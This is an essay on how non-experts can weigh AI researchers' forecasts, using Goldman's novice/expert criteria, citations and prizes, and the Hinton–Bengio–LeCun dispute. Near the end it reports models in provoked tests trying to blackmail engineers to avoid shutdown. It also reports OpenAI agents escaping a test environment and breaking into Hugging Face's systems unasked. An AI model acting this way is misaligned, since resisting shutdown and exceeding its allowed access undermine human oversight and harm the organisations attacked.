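# Whom to trust on AI forecasts: expertise, credentials and prizes in judging AI researchers

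## How a non-expert can choose between experts

Prominent researchers make public forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) that cannot all be true. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most present-day systems, has warned since 2023 that machines more intelligent than people may one day take control from them. Yann LeCun, who did much of the early work on neural networks, thinks this danger is hugely exaggerated. Governments and employers have reason to care who is closer to the truth, but very few people in either can follow the technical dispute well enough to settle it. Most people instead judge the forecaster by job title, prizes, employer or past predictions. They rely on the researcher's standing, which is the authority that colleagues, the press, officials and the public grant the researcher. They defer to a researcher when they move their belief towards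 the researcher's view because the researcher holds it, and not because of the reasons given for it.

Philosophers call the problem of choosing between experts the novice/expert problem, and most later work follows the form Alvin Goldman gave it in *Experts* (2001). Two apparent experts contradict each other, and a novice has no opinions about the subject that he trusts enough to use. Goldman asks whether he can have good reason to believe one of them more than the other while remaining a novice. Scientists judge their colleagues partly by comparing their colleagues' answers with their own, but a novice has no answers to compare. Reputation is not enough to identify an expert either, because Goldman's definition requires a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, not just slightly more knowledge than other people have, and the ability to use those beliefs to answer new questions.

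### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice might use to judge two experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice who watches Hinton and LeCun debate will understand some of their claims, but their arguments rest mostly on statements whose truth a novice cannot assess, which Goldman calls esoteric. One example is the claim that present training methods could produce a system with goals of its own. If one speaker answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes this as some evidence, though not conclusive, that the first knows the subject better. He adds that a quick and polished delivery can mislead. Thomas Grundmann, in his handbook chapter *Experts*, doubts that performance in debate is substantial evidence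 of expertise, because a quack may do as well as a real expert or better. For AI, Grundmann's view seems sounder, because the best-known figures on each side have had many interviews in which to practise.

Experts often give non-experts no argument to judge. The Prindle Institute's *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse* uses the term "black-box expertise" for opinions that experts present without any method, evidence or reasoning that others could inspect. One example is the consulting firm McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the world economy, for which the firm cited a proprietary database and more than 100 unnamed experts. Another is a remark by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who put the chance of catastrophe soon after the arrival of human-level systems at perhaps 50/50. The criticism applies more to the remark than to Christiano, who has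 published long essays on how AI might go wrong, though few people who saw the number in a headline will have read them.

Credentials look more promising, because anyone can look them up. In AI, the credentials that the general public hears about are mostly prizes. The Association for Computing Machinery gives the Turing Award each year, and many people call it the Nobel Prize of computing. The 2018 award went to Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, the pioneers of deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on data). In 2024 John Hopfield and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

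Goldman treats a credential as a record that the people who conferred it agreed the holder had mastered the field's methods and accepted facts. It is therefore only as reliable as their judgment, and it covers only what they examined. Prizes such as the Turing Award were given for research, not forecasts. The Turing Award doesn't help a non-expert choose between Hinton and LeCun anyway, because both hold it. A credential can also become a less reliable guide over time. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS.

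An expert's financial interests are often fairly easy to discover, and they can matter. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If only one of two experts has a motive to distort the truth, the novice should lean towards the other, but this is seldom the case in AI. Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta, and a hostile observer can find a motive for either view, since alarm makes a technology seem powerful and reassurance keeps regulators away. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole discipline shares, such as a habit of overstating results to outsiders to win funds. The colleagues a novice might consult would then have the same bias.

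Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source. A novice can check some of an expert's past answers without sharing the expertise, he argues, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be plain to everybody later. In 2000, only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anybody there will be able to tell. A person who repeatedly gets such things right in advance has shown knowledge that a novice can recognise. The novice then also has some reason to trust the people whom that person trains or recommends. However, track records are often hard to get. A juror cannot collect the records of the expert witnesses, and a newspaper reader will rarely find a list of what Hinton and LeCun predicted ten years ago that includes the misses.

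### When agreement counts

Agreement among experts needs separate treatment, because it is the evidence that people reach for most readily and its value varies so much. Suppose that an expert, X, believes some claim H. How far this should move a novice depends on how much likelier X is to believe H if it is true than if it is false. Now a second expert, Y, agrees. Goldman shows that Y's agreement multiplies the first ratio by another one:

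P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is false)

If Y believes whatever X believes, the probability that Y agrees with X is 1 whether X is right or wrong. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, and the novice learns nothing new from Y's agreement. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the rate is the same when X is right as when X is wrong. Y's opinion adds something only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

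Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an expert X believes a claim H 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false, and that a novice starts out thinking H is 50% likely. Learning that X believes H should raise the novice's confidence to about 67%. Learning that a second, equally reliable expert reached the same view from separate evidence should raise it to 80%. If the novice instead hears from ten followers of X who merely repeat X's view, the novice's confidence should stay at 67%.

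Y is independent of X in this sense if Y could have caught X's mistake. Y may run a separate experiment, or may start from X's reasons, look for flaws that X never considered, and accept X's view after finding none. Experts can lack this independence even if they don't copy each other, because, as Goldman points out, two people in the same field have very often taken ideas from the same third person. AI researchers read many of the same papers, and many have worked for the same few companies, so a hundred signatures on an open letter may provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of separate judgements. Agreement among a small group of reliable people who think for themselves can be stronger evidence than agreement among a larger group.

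Repetition in the press is even weaker evidence. The New York Times, Bloomberg and dozens of other outlets carried McKinsey's $4.4 trillion figure, so a person who saw it in five places had still seen only one estimate. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, Jon Kåre Time (2025) draws on his work as a science journalist during the COVID-19 pandemic and admits that reporters often lack the competence to assess what experts tell them. In those cases, readers can mistake a quoted claim for one that someone has checked.

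In *When experts disagree*, David Coady grants that siding with the view more experts hold is often a bad idea. But he rejects the general principle that agreement among experts adds no evidence unless they reached their views independently, and he holds that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could mislead at least when followers have chosen their leader carefully from several candidates, because their choice is then some evidence that he is reliable, whereas a choice based on fame is evidence only that he is famous.

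### Whether using the evidence already takes expertise

Neil Levy, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence bear on reliability and that people use them. But he argues that in a lasting dispute, novices can't use them well without the knowledge they lack. They have to understand the issue to tell a strong rebuttal from one that merely sounds strong. To judge whether a consensus is independent enough, they have to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another, since scientists in every field do so. A biologist, for example, rightly accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. Good credentials can also be found on both sides of a dispute. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the campaigners whom historians have called "merchants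 of doubt". When a track record is easy to read, people have usually read it already and settled the dispute, so the remaining disputes are those in which the evidence is hard to use.

Levy compares a novice who judges between experts to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence. He argues that people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have. For example, someone who trusts universities will trust professors. The same problem arises with AI, where one person sees a senior post at Google as a recommendation, another sees it as a conflict of interest, and they can't use Goldman's criteria to determine who is right.

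Grundmann's chapter contains an answer, although he did not write it as a reply to Levy. He too thinks that most of the usual signs of expertise are of little use to laypeople, and that relying on agreement among experts is circular until one knows who the experts are. He argues that laypeople may take membership of the scientific community as a sign of at least minimal expertise, because science at its best selects people through training, open competition and criticism, and laypeople can know this without knowing any of the science. He then says they should side with the view on which a large majority of those members agree. This trust is provisional and lapses if they learn, perhaps from journalists, of fraud or of the exclusion of dissenters, as in Soviet biology under Lysenko.

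Levy could rightly respond that this extends trust once more, now from science as an institution to its members. But this trust has a reason that can be explained to someone who does not yet share it. The answer works less well for AI, because Hinton and LeCun both pass the first step, the second needs a broad consensus that may not exist, and much of the research happens inside companies, where outsiders cannot easily compete or criticise.

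Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, raise a further objection to Levy's earlier book *Bad Beliefs*. If people are rational whenever they defer to their own group's authorities, then groupthink is rational too. They use one of Levy's own examples, the nineteenth-century explorers who dismissed indigenous people's life-saving knowledge about diet. The explorers deferred constantly, on navigation and much else, but refused to defer to outsiders. Explaining what they did wrong requires a way to tell good deference from bad, so we again need something like Goldman's list.

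Levy's objection is also to a stronger claim than Goldman's. Goldman asked only whether a novice can justifiably give one expert more credence than another, which requires much less than settling the dispute. His list is better at ruling out weak candidates than at ranking strong ones, and Levy himself accepts that it filters out some unreliable testimony. In 2023, for example, many outlets reported that James Cameron, director of *The Terminator*, had warned the world about AI in 1984. A reader can tell that this is not expert testimony without understanding machine learning. But the same tests provide weak evidence at best for choosing between Hinton and LeCun.

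### Four kinds of forecast

How much evidence a non-expert has for trusting one expert over another depends partly on what the two are forecasting. Predictions about AI come in at least four kinds, which differ in whether events ever show the forecaster to be wrong.

Forecasts of technical results due soon, such as whether a system will reach a given score on a given test by next summer, come closest to Goldman's eclipse example. The answer arrives within months, so a forecaster can make dozens of such predictions, see which failed and adjust. Someone can also record how often the forecaster was right, though novices may still need help reading the results. Grundmann notes that scientists check many predictions in laboratories, with outcomes that laypeople cannot interpret.

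Forecasters get much less feedback on dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Someone who forecasts 2045 will get no decisive evidence for years, and because definitions of AGI vary, people may disagree about whether it has arrived even when that year comes. We can believe a forecast of an eclipse in 2130 because astronomers have correctly predicted so many earlier ones, but there have been no earlier AGIs to predict. The only forecasters tested so far are those who named a year that has already passed, and they learned that they were too early.

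Forecasts about jobs and the economy can be compared with the employment and output figures that statistical offices regularly publish, but it is hard to tell how much AI contributed to those figures. No one can observe the same economy without AI, so a claim like McKinsey's could remain in dispute long after the figures are published. Levy describes a similar dispute about the 2008 recession. Some researchers have attributed more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries to it, while others find that deaths from all causes tend to fall in recessions, and the conflict remains unresolved. A forecast of how many people will work in a named occupation is easier to check than a forecast of the value AI will add.

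Forecasters get the least feedback on forecasts of catastrophe. If the worst forecasts come true, there may be nobody left to check them. If nothing happens, that is only weak evidence about who was right. If one person put the chance of disaster at 50% and another at 1%, coming through safely would shift the odds between them by only about two to one in favour of the optimist. Even that evidence arrives only after the period of danger is over, and in Christiano's case the period begins only with human-level systems, whose arrival date is also disputed. Grundmann, like Goldman, requires an expert to meet an absolute standard as well as to surpass most people, so he counts Ptolemy as an expert for his time but does not count the phrenologist Franz Gall as an expert for any time. It is possible that nobody yet meets that standard on catastrophe, and perhaps on AGI dates. A novice can still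 ask both forecasters what they expect to see in the next year or two if they are right. The accuracy of those short-term predictions is evidence about the catastrophe only to the extent that the same reasoning produced both forecasts.

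## How researchers in AI gain standing

A non-expert can use a researcher's standing to judge their forecasts only if the researcher earned it through a skill that also helps with forecasting. AI researchers usually first gain standing through their papers, which colleagues are well placed to judge. Employers, journalists and governments then add to their standing, mostly without judging the research again.

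### From conference papers to government advice

AI researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences. The largest, NeurIPS, drew more than 20,000 people in 2020, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). A single paper can establish a researcher's reputation. Aidan Gomez was a 20-year-old intern at Google when he and seven colleagues wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models. By May 2023 he ran his own AI company, Cohere, and an Associated Press story carried by TRT World quoted him alongside Hinton and Bengio on whether AI might threaten human survival. Gomez thought such fears relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". He may be right, but the paper that established his reputation reported experiments in translating and parsing sentences and did not address whether AI threatens human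 survival.

Citations roughly measure how much other researchers use someone's work. Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded, announced in *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million* (2025) that he had passed one million citations on Google Scholar in October 2025. Profalytics' *Geoffrey E. Hinton* lists about 448,000 for Hinton, but it uses OpenAlex, a database that leaves out theses, books and reports that Google Scholar includes. Google Scholar's totals are typically 1.5 to 3 times as high, which would put Hinton between about 670,000 and 1.3 million there. The two figures therefore don't show that other researchers cite Bengio twice as often.

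Totals like these also depend on how many people work in a field. Scientific American's *‘Godfather of AI’ Breaks Major Science Research Record*, reprinted from *Nature*, reports that eight of the ten most-cited papers of this century are about machine learning. One of Bengio's papers, from 2014, introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Semafor's *AI ‘Godfather’ hits record 1 million citations on Google Scholar* (2025) compares that paper's roughly 105,000 citations with the 11,000 for Einstein's 1915 paper on general relativity, but few people would conclude that Bengio's paper is ten times as important. Alberto Martín Martín, an information scientist at the University of Granada, told *Nature* that Bengio's record is clearly outstanding, but he called raw citation counts "crude metrics" that some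 researchers have learnt to manipulate.

Researchers also gain standing through their students. Ilya Sutskever earned his doctorate under Hinton, co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto early in his career. Former students who do well improve their supervisor's reputation, and they often keep the supervisor's ideas. If they later agree with the supervisor about the future of AI, Goldman's point about independence applies, so their agreement may add little evidence.

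A senior company post gives a researcher money, computing power and an audience. Google bought Hinton's start-up, DNNresearch, in 2013, according to the Vector Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton*. He then worked half-time for the company, and the University of Toronto lists him as a Google vice president from October 2016 to 1 May 2023. Bengio is the only one of the three pioneers who never took a job with a technology giant. The top posts bring the most political access. In May 2023 the White House called in the chief executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss the risks of AI with Vice President Kamala Harris. Resigning can also raise a researcher's standing, at least with the press. Hinton said he had left Google so that he could speak more freely, and his departure made his warnings news around the world.

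Journalists sum up these careers with the label "godfather of AI". Hinton's university uses it too. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* introduces an interview titled "The Godfather in Conversation". The label suggests that Hinton founded the field, but the field already had its name in 1956, when he was eight. Journalists also apply the label to Bengio and LeCun, so it doesn't help readers choose between Hinton and LeCun, nor does the Turing Award, which both men won.

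Governments and international bodies tend to look for advisers who already have this kind of recognition. According to his website, Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, and sits on a United Nations scientific advisory board. He has also addressed the UN Security Council about uncontrolled AI. Unlike the other routes to standing, this one can broaden a researcher's knowledge in ways that matter for forecasting, because someone who chairs a long report on AI risks has to read evidence about misuse, jobs and security that a machine learning researcher could otherwise ignore. But a minister who sees a Turing Award, a million citations and a UN appointment on one CV may count them as three separate endorsements, when the citations and the appointment probably owe a good deal to the same research as the award.

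### Cumulative advantage

Recognition tends to bring more recognition, which sociologists call cumulative advantage or the Matthew effect. Robert Merton introduced the second name in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), taking it from a verse in Matthew's gospel about giving more to those who already have. He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. They had seen this mainly when a famous scientist and an unknown one wrote a paper together or made the same discovery separately. One physicist was irritated when he was young that famous people got the credit for things he had also worked out, and once he was famous he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton thought the laureates' testimony was more believable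 because they had benefited from the effect.

Most accounts credit the idea of generative adversarial networks to Ian Goodfellow, who was then a doctoral student in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory. Goodfellow was the first of eight authors on the paper that introduced the networks, and Bengio was the last, but Semafor wrote that Bengio pioneered them.

Merton also thought the effect had some use. According to a study he cites, a chemist reads only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. A well-known name helps readers decide what to read, though good work by unknown people may go unread.

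Famous scientists may do better work, so it is hard to measure how much of their recognition comes from status. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) addressed this problem in *Matthew* by studying life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of American research, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. The appointment is a major honour, but it also brings a large budget that could improve a scientist's later work, so their main test used only papers published before it. They paired each of these papers with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but had not received the appointment. The two papers in each of the 3,636 pairs came from the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, and had collected citations at nearly the same rate until the appointment. If the new investigator's paper was then cited more, better quality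 was an unlikely explanation, because the appointment could not change a paper already in print.

Most of the papers gained little or nothing, but those published in the year before the appointment received about a third more citations than the matched papers over the following ten years (24 on top of an average of 68). Azoulay and colleagues call this effect relatively small but meaningful. It was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and it was also larger for papers on new topics and for scientists who had been less eminent. Azoulay told MIT News that the honour adds little to a paper already published in *Cell*, *Nature* or *Science*. Scientists seem to rely on status mainly when they have little other evidence of a paper's quality.

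This suggests that status influences public debate about AI more than it influenced these biologists, although the study did not test that. The biologists could understand the papers they cited, while most people can't understand Hinton's, and a forecast about AI in 2045 is harder to judge than a new paper on cells.

Small differences can also grow when recognition brings money. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a funding competition in which applicants who scored just above the cut-off later received more than twice as much funding as those just below it, partly because the losers stopped applying. Prizes have a similar cut-off. Merton said that scientists who deserve a great prize but never get it occupy "the 41st chair", a reference to the French Academy, which has only 40 seats and left out Descartes and Molière. There may be many such people in computing.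 *The missing Nobels* (Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, 2026) ranked the 99 most prestigious international science prizes and found that computer science gets few of them for its size. This probably concentrates attention on the few researchers who win one.

### How neural networks made their defenders famous

For much of Hinton's career his subject, neural networks, was what WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* calls an "obscure and seemingly fruitless effort". A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper that popularised backpropagation, which makes those adjustments by working backwards from the network's errors. But computers were slow and data scarce, and most AI researchers preferred other methods, such as hand-written rules or statistical techniques that they understood better. From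 2004 to 2013 Hinton directed a Canadian research programme, with Bengio and LeCun among its participants, that helped the minority who worked on neural networks to continue.

In 2012, Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever, entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs. Each program had five guesses per photograph. Theirs missed the right label on about 15% of photographs, compared with about 26% for the best rival. Within a few years, most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks, and technology companies were competing to hire people who could train them. By then, the researchers who had defended neural networks when they were unfashionable had become the authorities on AI.

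The pioneers were right when most of their colleagues were wrong, and many people treat this history as a track record. It is good evidence that they can judge a research method and that a majority view doesn't easily move them. But every field has people who spend decades on an unpopular idea, and only those whose idea succeeds are asked to forecast the future of humanity. The pioneers also expected neural networks to work but gave no firm date. Hinton began this research in the 1970s, so nobody could have inferred from his confidence that the breakthrough would come in 2012 rather than 1992.

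### How the fear of extinction became respectable

The idea that AI might wipe out humanity gained its standing differently, because its best-known early advocates had little standing in machine learning. They included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2009 a panel of the main American association for AI research was sceptical about both an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and any large-scale loss of human control over intelligent machines.

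*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collects some of the words that critics have used about people who worry about AI risk, including "luddite", "pseudoscientific" and "Terminator-like fantasies". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, shares the worry and compares its opponents to people who deny climate change, so his survey is far from neutral. He argues that those who cite AI researchers' doubts about the risk are citing the wrong experts. Most AI researchers, he says, specialise in something like computer vision, and knowing how to build AI is different from knowing whether it is safe, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits.

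By then the worry already had one supporter with impeccable credentials, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook. Russell said that when technical audiences first heard the argument, some denied that the problem could be real, others said there were more important things to work on, and others immediately proposed a simple solution.

Bengio and Hinton joined him in 2023. In March, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. Hinton did not sign. He called a pause "utterly unrealistic" (Fortune, 2023), but said he was "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk" and that until very recently he had thought the danger was a long way off.

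On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first. Hinton and Bengio headed the list, and Russell also signed, but LeCun did not. The heads of three leading AI companies signed too: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

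The sentence contained no probability, date or explanation of how extinction might happen, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it. It was weak evidence about the size of the danger, but it made the worry much harder to dismiss as science fiction. People who feared extinction had long needed to argue that AI researchers were the wrong experts, but now they could appeal to authority themselves by citing two of the most famous AI researchers alive. If Yampolskiy's comparison with cement is right, it applies to Hinton in 2023 as much as to the panel in 2009.

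Hinton's change of mind deserves more weight than his fame does. He had worked on neural networks for decades, and he revised his view of their ability to reason after seeing what they could now do. For a non-expert, that is a sign that the systems had surprised someone who knew them well. It is a weaker sign that his new view of their dangers is correct.

### Disputes over attention and credit

Other people had warned about AI from inside Google before Hinton left. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her. Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had supported Gebru, in early 2021.

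When Hinton's warnings filled the news in May 2023, Mitchell told the Associated Press she was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. She called it a privilege to be able to skip over discrimination, hate language and other present harms "to worry about something farther off". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and another former Google employee, told Fast Company that his publicity was an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had not helped when younger colleagues were taking real risks. Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

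*A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* quotes a television interview in which Hinton was asked whether he wished he had supported whistleblowers such as Gebru. He said that their concerns were "rather different" from his. He added that it was easier to raise concerns after leaving a company, and that their concerns were less "existentially serious" than the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

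The first part of this reply is fair. The Daily Dot quoted an online critic who claimed that Hinton was raising the same concerns for which Google had pushed Gebru out, but a takeover by intelligent machines was not one of Gebru's concerns. Hinton's remark about leaving first helps him less, because it is a reason to support colleagues who spoke up while they still had jobs to lose. His claim that his worry is more serious assumes that a takeover is likely enough to matter, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. Researchers can also hold both kinds of concern. Bengio had talked about biased data, automated weapons and lost jobs for years before 2023.

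Mitchell's complaint matters to a non-expert whether or not Hinton behaved well, because most people hear about the dangers of AI from whoever the press interviews. If journalists choose by fame, the public will hear most about the dangers that famous researchers worry about, even if other dangers are more likely.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, complains instead that the pioneers have received credit for other people's work. He is himself well known for long short-term memory, a kind of neural network that he and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997 and that companies later used widely for speech recognition and translation. In 2015 he criticised a review of deep learning that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had written for *Nature*. He said the three cited one another heavily and left out earlier researchers, such as Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained networks with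 many layers in Ukraine in the 1960s. He also points out that Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish mathematician, published the method behind backpropagation in 1970, and argues that Goodfellow's adversarial networks are a version of an idea Schmidhuber published in the early 1990s.

The people Schmidhuber criticises have answered him. Hinton said in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. Goodfellow and his co-authors said that their method trains entirely through a contest between two networks, while one of Schmidhuber's designs uses the contest only to assist training. LeCun told the New York Times in 2016 that Schmidhuber was obsessed with recognition and kept claiming credit he did not deserve.

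Schmidhuber is right about Linnainmaa, and Hinton's answer does not contradict him. Schmidhuber's claim about adversarial networks is harder to settle, because it depends on how similar two ideas must be before the second counts as a copy. Scientists also earn credit for more than being first. The 2012 result persuaded a whole field to change its methods, which no earlier paper on neural networks had done. Still, the dispute fits the pattern Merton's laureates described, in which the best-known of several people with similar ideas gets most of the recognition.

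In May 2023, days after Hinton left Google, the Guardian interviewed Schmidhuber and called him the "father of AI". He said fears about the technology were misplaced. If prize committees and journalists had accepted more of his claims to credit over the years, the most famous founder of deep learning might now be telling the public not to worry, even though the evidence about the danger would be the same.

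## The case for trusting the pioneers of the field

When deciding whom to believe about AI, many people turn to the researchers who invented its main methods. In November 2026 Hinton said there was "a significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity, in an interview for Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. His interviewer asked readers why they wouldn't listen to a man who had devoted his life to the science of how AI works. There are good reasons to listen to Hinton and to the other two pioneers, Bengio and LeCun, but LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio.

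### What the pioneers have in their favour

All three have worked on neural networks since the 1980s or earlier. In 1986 Hinton proposed a method for predicting the next word in a sequence, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, and companies now train language models on the same task. LeCun led a project at Bell Labs that taught a neural network to read handwritten cheques, and Bengio helped him. Bengio later applied attention, a technique that lets a network pick out the most relevant words in a text, to machine translation, and the designers of the transformer built on that work. When the three discuss whether a system could acquire goals of its own, they draw on a far better understanding of how these systems work than a journalist or an economist has.

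*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on how far to defer to the three, accepts this but points out that other experienced deep learning researchers have the same knowledge. The people building the newest models know more about the details of those models. The essay lists only one big paper by any of the pioneers in the previous five years. That count seems harsh, but companies do keep much of their latest work secret, and Hinton has not worked at one since 2023.

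The pioneers' long and successful bet on neural networks gives them a better claim to special trust, but how much it tells us about their next forecast depends on why they were right. Hinton has said that he thought in biological terms because his father was a biologist, and that symbolic reasoning was clearly not at the core of biological intelligence. Robert Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, writes that this was partly the wrong reason. He says neural networks probably succeed because they can represent things in very rich ways, using many numbers at once, and that backpropagation has little in common with how brains learn. Wright admits that he did not grasp the power of Hinton's approach at the time, and asks whether Hinton did.

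One reader of the essay objected that the pioneers imitated the brain because it is so capable, and that their networks turned out to be capable too. This is a fair defence of their choice of method. But predicting when AI will overtake people also requires knowing how quickly networks improve with more data and computing power, which the pioneers had not worked out when they chose that method.

Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are also more believable because they cast doubt on the value of their own life's work. Most people who had spent decades on a technology would like to think it will do good. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* reports that Hinton told the Guardian humanity might have been better off if it had never developed AI. He also left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

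Hinton gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have, since he was 75 and said it was time to retire. His warnings can also help his reputation as well as harm it, because they imply that he helped to create something that might take over the world. In a 2026 documentary, he says that his reputation has made him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it fully for this cause. We can admire this, but a campaigner has less reason than a neutral scientist to dwell on the evidence against his view.

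LeCun has also spoken against his employer's interests. While he worked at Meta, which was spending heavily on large language models, he said publicly that such models would not reach human-level intelligence. A non-expert who gives Hinton credit for candour should give LeCun some too.

### What each of them thinks

Hinton long believed that AI would improve by becoming more like the brain. In 2022 he published the forward-forward algorithm, a training method meant to be closer to how brains might learn. Working on it convinced him that backpropagation would outperform any method inspired by the brain, and he has said this is why he began to worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. He also argues that many copies of one digital system can each learn something different and then share all of it, which people cannot do.

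He therefore expects AI to become "much more intelligent than us", though he told an audience in June 2026 that this was a guess, according to Fortune (2026). He compares present systems to a tiger cub, which is a charming pet until it grows up. He thinks an AI could do terrible harm without a body, by manipulating people through conversation, designing viruses or attacking computer networks. He wants companies to slow down before AI systems can develop their own successors without human help. He also wants much more money spent on finding out whether people can build AIs that "will always like us more than they like themselves", as he put it in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*.

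Bengio worries most about agency, meaning a system's capacity to act in the world rather than just answer questions. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models which could evade human control were "on the horizon", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He has compared the current path to Russian roulette with humanity, and he points out that climate change gave governments decades to respond, while AI may not. His proposed remedy is AI that explains and predicts things without having goals of its own, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

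LeCun thinks language models are the wrong kind of system to worry about. He argues that they learn mainly from text and so lack lasting memory, the ability to plan, and the understanding of the physical world that even a cat has. He expects researchers to reach human-level AI eventually by other methods, and he has founded a company to work on them. He does not expect those systems to want power, because he thinks the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals and not from intelligence. He thinks engineers could build them to pursue only the objectives people set, within fixed limits. In 2023 he told the BBC that asking how to make such AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered before turbojets existed, and engineers later made them reliable through testing and repair.

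The disagreement is therefore partly about whether present methods can produce something more intelligent than people, and partly about whether people could correct their mistakes. Hinton answers the turbojet comparison by saying that "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance". He also thinks that language models already behave in worrying ways. In July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he cited cases in which they had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. These cases came from tests designed to provoke such behaviour, so LeCun can reasonably doubt how much we can learn from them about ordinary use.

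In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack a real company. This incident is harder to dismiss, and it counts against the view that today's systems are too limited to cause control problems. But people discovered the attack, stopped it and began to fix the weaknesses it had exposed, which is how LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe. Both men can find support in the incident, so it doesn't settle their disagreement.

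### Their records on AI progress

Hinton told the New Yorker in 2015 that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". In August 2025 he said he had once thought AGI was 30 to 50 years away, but that a reasonable bet was now five to 20 years, according to *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025). Bengio has also shortened his forecast. He said in a TED talk that "we thought AI would happen in decades or centuries", but that it might take only a few years.

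LeCun has shortened his estimate too, though by less. In late 2023 he thought that machines with common sense were decades away, and in October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and could well take much longer. His record on methods is mixed. In 2016 he argued that machines would do most of their learning from data that no person had labelled, and developers later trained language models this way. In January 2022, however, he said that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun can reply that a correct answer is not the same as understanding, although he chose the example himself.

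All three thus expected slower progress than occurred. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* makes the same criticism and adds that almost everyone else also failed to foresee the pace of progress. The essay concludes that AI has no experts comparable to the physicists who predicted the power of the atomic bomb. Hinton and Bengio deserve credit for admitting the error, since a forecaster who never revises a view is not learning from events. But their revised dates have not yet been tested, and a person who was wrong by decades in one direction may next be wrong in the other, particularly after a vivid surprise.

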